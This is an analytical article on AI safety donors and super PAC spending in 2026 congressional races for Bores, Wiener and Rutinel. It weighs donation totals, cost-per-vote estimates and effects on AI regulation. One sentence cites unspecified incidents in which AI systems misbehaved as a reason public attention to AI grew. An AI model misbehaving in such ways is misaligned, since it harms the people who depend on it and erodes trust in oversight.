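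The clearest case is You Can Push Back, which spent $977,000 for Rutinel, about 18% of the total. Larsen was its only donor, and it had also supported Bores. The amount matches The Information's figure of "just $1 million" in AI super PAC money for Rutinel.

Somos PAC, a Latino group, spent another $1.3 million, and Nuestro PAC, which received money from Somos, spent $315,000 attacking Bird. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, had given Somos $2 million through a related nonprofit. If their gift covered all of this spending, about $1.6 million, technology executives supplied nearly half of the $5.5 million. But people give to Latino political groups for many reasons, and winning a swing district with a Latino candidate is a more obvious one than AI.

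The remaining $3 million came from Latino Victory Fund and Latino Victory Project. Latino Victory Project does not report its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its $1 million came from people who care about AI.

The advertisements focused on immigration. Many candidates publish instructions for friendly super PACs on their websites, a practice known as redboxing. Colorado Newsline's *How mysterious super PACs and ‘redboxing’ are influencing Colorado’s Democratic primaries* found that Rutinel's instructions called for every video to mention Bird by name and tell voters about a vote she had cast on ICE. His campaign updated the instructions in June, and four days later Latino Victory announced another $1 million in advertising. Think Big had also attacked Bores over ICE. In both states, groups partly funded by people with an interest in AI had decided that Democratic voters cared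 more about immigration than about AI.

Bird responded to the technology money by saying that "our district isn't for sale". She also had about $1.7 million in outside help, mostly from groups that support women candidates and abortion rights, and her website carried equally detailed instructions for them. Rutinel still had roughly three times as much outside help.

Leading the Future stayed out of this race. The week before the primary, The Information listed Rutinel's race among those in which the rival AI networks had not clashed. Bird, who opposed the 2024 bill, would have been a friendlier candidate for the industry to support, an option it never had in Manhattan. Leading the Future apparently passed up this chance, which is further evidence that its campaign against Bores was not simply an effort to elect people who agreed with it.

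### Why did Anthropic employees give so much to Rutinel?

Transformer's tracker lists 35 Anthropic employees who gave Rutinel at least $1,000. At least 31 of them had also given to Bores or Wiener, and 26 had given to both. Those 31 people supplied about $175,000 of his $191,863, or 91%.

Contribution limits help explain this. Donors who had already given Bores and Wiener the maximum had very few other candidates to choose from if they still wanted to give directly to legislators who had regulated AI. Much of the money for Rutinel arrived after March 2026, when many of these donors had already reached the limit for Bores.

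Donors had two reasons to support Rutinel that did not apply to the other two candidates. His main primary opponent had opposed AI regulation in the legislature, so the choice between them could change how the district's representative voted on it. And if he won the primary, he would have an even chance of taking a seat from a Republican, which would appeal to anyone who expected a Democratic House to be more willing to regulate AI or who wanted one for partisan reasons.

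Rutinel's past campaigning against meat may also have helped. Many effective altruists care about farmed animals, and some had liked Bores's support for alternative proteins. Personal recommendations are another possible explanation. In April, at about the time that gifts to Rutinel picked up, Neyman was offering more detailed advice on donations to people who filled out a form. The timing is only suggestive, and the donors were so closely connected that they could easily have heard about Rutinel from one another.

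### How did the two races compare with Manhattan?

| | Bores | Wiener | Rutinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Lost by 4 points | Finished first, about 13 points ahead (early count) | Won by about 26 points (partial count) |
| General election | Did not reach it | 11 points ahead of another Democrat when she conceded | Beat a Republican incumbent in a toss-up district |
| AI in the campaign | Main subject of news coverage and a major issue in debates | A policy topic on which the main candidates broadly agreed | Little discussed; advertising focused on immigration |
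| Support before AI safety donors became important | Two terms in the Assembly, but AI safety donors gave heavily from the first day | About $934,000 raised before he declared, and a long local career | Over $1 million in six weeks, mostly in gifts under $100 |

Wiener and Rutinel each won their primaries comfortably. The closest contest between Democrats was in Manhattan. Only Rutinel then had to win a district where half the voters usually chose a Republican. His November race looked the most competitive, but its result depended heavily on how voters felt about the two national parties.

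How prominent AI became in each race had little to do with how much the candidate had done about it. Wiener had written two of the country's best-known AI safety bills, yet he spent the year answering questions about Gaza and taxes on billionaires. AI became the main story in the Manhattan race because Leading the Future attacked a candidate over it and other rich donors responded. In the other two races, the groups favouring regulation spent money without a visible opponent, so reporters had no conflict to cover.

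The candidates also differed in how much they needed AI safety donors to get started. Bores relied on them from the day he announced. Wiener's exploratory committee raised its money before Neyman's appeal, though some of it may have come from admirers of SB 1047, which he introduced while the committee was fundraising. Rutinel was more clearly independent of these donors. In his first six weeks he raised more than five times what Anthropic employees would eventually give him, through tens of thousands of small gifts.

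## What did the donations achieve?

AI safety donors probably did not decide who won either seat. Bores lost and Wiener led by more votes than their money could plausibly have gained. Their early gifts may have helped Bores look like a serious candidate, though the evidence is thin. His race then drew a lot of attention to AI regulation, mostly because of the super PACs. After June, legislators and candidates kept proposing AI laws, some of them stricter than the RAISE Act.

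### How did the forecasts compare with the Manhattan result?

Bores got 34.9% of the vote, above the 25% average in Neyman's October model but well within its range. About 108,000 people voted, a fifth more than Neyman had assumed, so 1,000 votes equaled slightly less than one percentage point. Neyman was least accurate on outside spending. He had guessed that Leading the Future would spend about $2 million if Bores's fundraising drew it into the race, but its side spent $8.15 million.

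Bores's loss is weak evidence against the estimates, because Neyman thought Bores would probably lose. In the last quarter of 2025, people from AI safety groups and employees of AI companies gave Bores about $784,000. By Neyman's estimate, that raised his chance of winning by seven to nine percentage points. Dickens calculated a wider range of two to 22 points. An increase of that size usually doesn't change who wins, even if the donations were worth the money.

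Bores's losing margin of 4,303 votes is more informative. Neyman's calculation started from the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. The table uses Neyman's two estimates of the cost of gaining a vote.

| | At $300 per vote (October 2025) | At $700 per vote (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of closing a gap of 4,303 votes | $1.3 million | $3.0 million |
| Extra donors needed, at $3,500 each | 369 | 861 |
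| Votes gained from $460,000 of AI-linked gifts | About 1,500 | About 660 |

The Information put the gap at 5,000 votes in the week of the primary, which would raise the cost to $1.5 million or $3.5 million. The last row uses $460,000 instead of $784,000 to exclude general-election money. About 41% of what Anthropic employees gave Bores was for the general election, and $460,000 is what remains if the same share holds for all the AI-linked donors. Without their gifts from that quarter, Bores would have lost by roughly 5,000 to 5,800 votes.

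Another $3 million might not have elected Bores. Both prices were guesses about the effect of a few thousand dollars, and each additional million usually gains fewer votes per dollar. Neyman's figure had more than doubled in six months. By the spring, 1,142 people had given Bores more than $200, and to raise the extra money he would have needed three-quarters that many new donors, all giving the primary maximum. His opponents could also have spent more, since Leading the Future had plenty of money left.

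The spending in June gives a rough check. Groups supporting Bores had reported about $5.5 million by the end of May and spent $19.3 million in total. If a super PAC dollar is worth a quarter of a campaign dollar, the extra money equals about $3.4 million in Bores's own account, slightly more than the table's higher price for closing the gap. At $700 a vote, it should have gained him four or five points. Instead, he went from an average lead of two points over Lasher in the mid-May polls to a four-point loss. Bloomberg's money, Think Big's last attacks and late-deciding voters all affected that swing, so the advertising may still have helped. But this is weak evidence that a few million dollars more would have been enough.

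Volunteers could not easily have closed the gap either. At Neyman's rate of five to ten hours per vote, they would have needed another 21,500 to 43,000 hours of canvassing and phone calls.

### Did early money bring Bores credibility and endorsements?

Without this effect, Neyman's launch-day estimate of the cost of a percentage point would have been two and a half times higher.

On its ActBlue page for Bores, 314 Action, a group that backs scientists running for office, cited the $1.2 million his launch raised in 24 hours. But the group had supported him since his first Assembly race in 2022, so the money cannot have won it over. The progressive group Our Revolution gave a different reason for its support in *Alex Bores for Congress in NY-12*, saying that technology billionaires were spending millions to stop him.

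Nadler and Hochul, whose endorsements probably carried the most weight with older Democrats, both chose Lasher despite Bores's much larger early fundraising total.

Bores's own advertising cannot explain his rise in the polls. His campaign told The Verge (2026) that it bought its first advertisements on 11 May, nearly seven months after he entered the race. By then he was already one of the front-runners. Early donors had therefore paid for very little of what voters had seen, and much of their money was still in the bank. The money may have helped in ways that leave no record, such as convincing a union that Bores could afford to compete in June. But press coverage and Public First's advertisements could also explain the rise, and nobody who endorsed him seems to have said publicly that fundraising was the reason.

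### How much attention did the race bring to AI regulation?

The effect on attention to AI is easier to see, though most of it came from super PAC money. According to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the year's primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. He told The Intercept that this "really served to elevate the issue of AI," though in his concession speech, reported by NOTUS, he said, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI."

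Leo Schwartz of The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, because its attacks had turned an otherwise quiet primary into national news. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, told Schwartz that AI was "now a litmus test for other candidates". His claim was premature, since AI still ranked low among voters' concerns and was a minor subject in the San Francisco and Colorado races.

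Most Americans already wanted more regulation. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026, before almost all of the advertising in Manhattan, in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Later events also made AI more prominent, including several incidents in which AI systems misbehaved and the resignation of an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, in September. Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after Coxon resigned. The resignation seems to have prompted the members of Congress to contact him, but they would hardly have turned to a defeated state legislator if the race had not made him well known.

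Donors to Bores's committee can claim a modest share of the credit for this. They helped an underdog pay for a serious campaign after the RAISE Act had made him a target.

### Did the attacks frighten other legislators?

The main evidence that the attacks on Bores deterred other lawmakers comes from Neyman, whose contacts in Washington told him in the spring that making an example of Bores was working. Six days before the vote, Fortune (2026) reported Bores's own warning that the attacks would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress. Both men were asking people to help Bores at the time and had reason to stress the danger. Neyman's contacts may well have been right, but he did not name anyone who had dropped a bill.

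Campaign Legal Center, which favours tighter campaign finance rules, gives a more general reason to take the threat seriously. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it argues that large election spending often shapes what officials do once in office, and that AI companies and investors are copying the cryptocurrency industry.

The day before the primary, Kelsey Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that "The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI" and noted that Bores had gained support after the attacks began. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) offered the explanation in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that voters overwhelmingly want AI regulation and that no amount of PAC money can overcome this.

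Politicians' actions after June mostly support Piper. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, won his race for the Utah Senate. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned against AI super PAC money. He told Axios, "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." In New York, Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE in the state Senate, had closely watched what happened to Bores, his co-author, and still introduced his stricter follow-up bill in late October.

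Before the November election, Lasher endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, according to Hashim and Irwin. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, though some aimed to help the industry grow. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development.

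In perhaps the most telling case, Hashim and Irwin found that the Leading the Future network had spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The network's leaders could not easily convince Congress that sponsoring AI restrictions was dangerous while helping to re-elect a member who had done it.

The network was also becoming less frightening. It reported no new donations from July to September, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested. Its side spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest bet in a competitive general election, and the candidate lost in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost. OpenAI's chief executive,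 Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

However, the legislators who spoke up after June were, by definition, not deterred, and anyone who quietly decided against writing a bill would not appear in these reports. Most state legislatures work mainly in the first half of the year, so the early 2027 sessions will be the first good test of whether fewer members sponsor AI bills. By then, members will have had recent reminders of the money involved. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, described super PACs on both sides spending on state races in August.

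Congress's inaction is less useful as evidence. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. But Congress had also failed to pass major AI laws before Leading the Future existed, so it could have failed again without the network's threats.

It is even harder to tell how much donors helped legislators stay willing to regulate AI despite the attacks. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Public First was also signalling to politicians that it would support those who led on AI regulation. A legislator considering an AI bill in late 2026 could expect generous help as well as attacks. Direct donors contributed to that expectation, but the worrying news about AI was probably more important, and it would have pushed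 politicians towards regulation anyway.

### Could AI safety money have decided Wiener's race?

Money from AI company employees and Public First Action almost certainly did not decide Wiener's race. He led by 19,282 votes when Chan conceded. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given his committee about $375,000 by the summer, and Public First Action spent $3 million supporting him in October. If each dollar of that $3 million is worth a quarter of a dollar given to the campaign, the total is equivalent to about $1.1 million in campaign money. At Neyman's two estimates of the cost per vote in Manhattan, that would have gained Wiener between 1,600 and 3,800 votes.

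*Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) called the contest a tight race, and later ballots may have narrowed the gap. For the AI money to have been decisive, even at the higher figure, Chan would have needed nearly 56% of the votes still uncounted when she conceded, but she had won less than 45% of those already counted. This calculation leaves out Public First's spending on the race earlier in the year, but that spending would have had to be several times as large to change the conclusion.

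Wiener had a long head start and did not need these donors to become a credible candidate. Without them he might have raised somewhat less money, but he would still have been the favourite.

The win may matter for AI policy even if the donors did not cause it. *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), which his campaign published in May, promised "common sense guard rails on AI development". He went much further after the election, telling a San Francisco audience on 3 December that Congress should take "very strong action" within its first 100 days, according to Lotz. In Lotz's summary, he wanted to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, only once strong safeguards were in place, "if ever". He also called for a cap on the computing power that companies use for research and training.

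Wiener's other plans are closer to his state laws. *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an interview with MIT Technology Review, lists a strong federal regulator, testing and audits, whistleblower protections and a required kill switch. He opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws and would seek a seat on a select committee on AI if House Democrats create one.

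These proposals partly answer donors who feared that legislators who wrote modest state laws would never ask for more. A block on self-improving AI is a much stronger demand than anything in SB 53. So far, though, Wiener has only made that demand in a speech, and he will not take his seat until January 2027. He described himself as only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress would act. Pho observed in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (2026) that Wiener would join a Democratic majority that seemed ready to regulate AI, but as a freshman with uncertain influence over it.

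That majority makes Wiener's votes less valuable and his skill at writing laws more valuable. Chan would probably have voted for AI regulation too. Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that both candidates wanted regulation but disagreed about how to do it. Donors hoped for a member who would draft bills and persuade colleagues to pass them, and nobody can judge whether they got one until Wiener has been in Congress for some time.

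### How did donors and organisers judge the effort?

As of early December 2026, Neyman does not appear to have published a retrospective on his estimates, and few donors have said publicly whether they would give again. The organisers who did comment had reputations to protect. Before the primary, Brad Carson of Public First had said that his side would win whichever candidate won. Afterwards, he more candidly told The Information that the result was a "tactical defeat" and said he hoped it would increase support for his network's agenda. After the November elections, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan.

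The harshest assessments came from outside the donor community. Rogelberg concluded that AI companies on both sides were "getting very little in return" for their election spending. Kovacevich thought it was too early to call either strategy a success or a failure, and expected a Democratic Congress to work on bipartisan AI legislation whatever the super PACs did. Campaign Legal Center objected to the spending on principle and counted both Anthropic and OpenAI among the small group of companies and investors trying to buy influence.

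Rogelberg was writing mainly about super PACs, but part of the criticism also applies to gifts of $3,500. Neyman valued Bores highly because he expected Bores to be almost the only member of Congress who understood AI safety and put it first. Voters instead chose Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act who now favours aggressive federal regulation. If Lasher works hard on AI safety, electing Bores would have added less than Neyman supposed, though Neyman's reasoning holds up better if Lasher only votes for other members' bills.

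Donors who had given Bores $7,000 should have gotten half of it back by late August, under the rule in the FEC's *General contributions after a primary loss*. No total for Bores's refunds seems to be public. Gifts from Anthropic employees alone would have included roughly $108,000 for the general election. Donors could give their refunds to another candidate, such as Wiener, unless they had already given him the maximum.

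Some people in the community kept recommending donations to candidates after the defeat, as the July 2026 donation guide on Thing of Things did. The Information reported that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was directing small amounts of money from the technology industry to fellow Democrats because he thought voters would object to it less than to billionaires' cheques.

Larger funders moved into races that did not involve legislators who had written AI laws. Guardrails Alliance turned to attacking candidates the AI industry supported. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the targets included both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. The group had spent $1.2 million on these attacks by mid-October, and a new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending.

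Public First Action began a $15 million project in July to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project addressed a gap in conservative support left by donations to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, who were all Democrats.

On 15 September, Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that works with existing groups in 11 battleground states to develop a shared Democratic agenda on AI. Gioino reported that it had already raised $10 million and aimed to raise another $20 million in 2027. By comparison, Bores's campaign committee had raised about $3.7 million by the eve of the vote.
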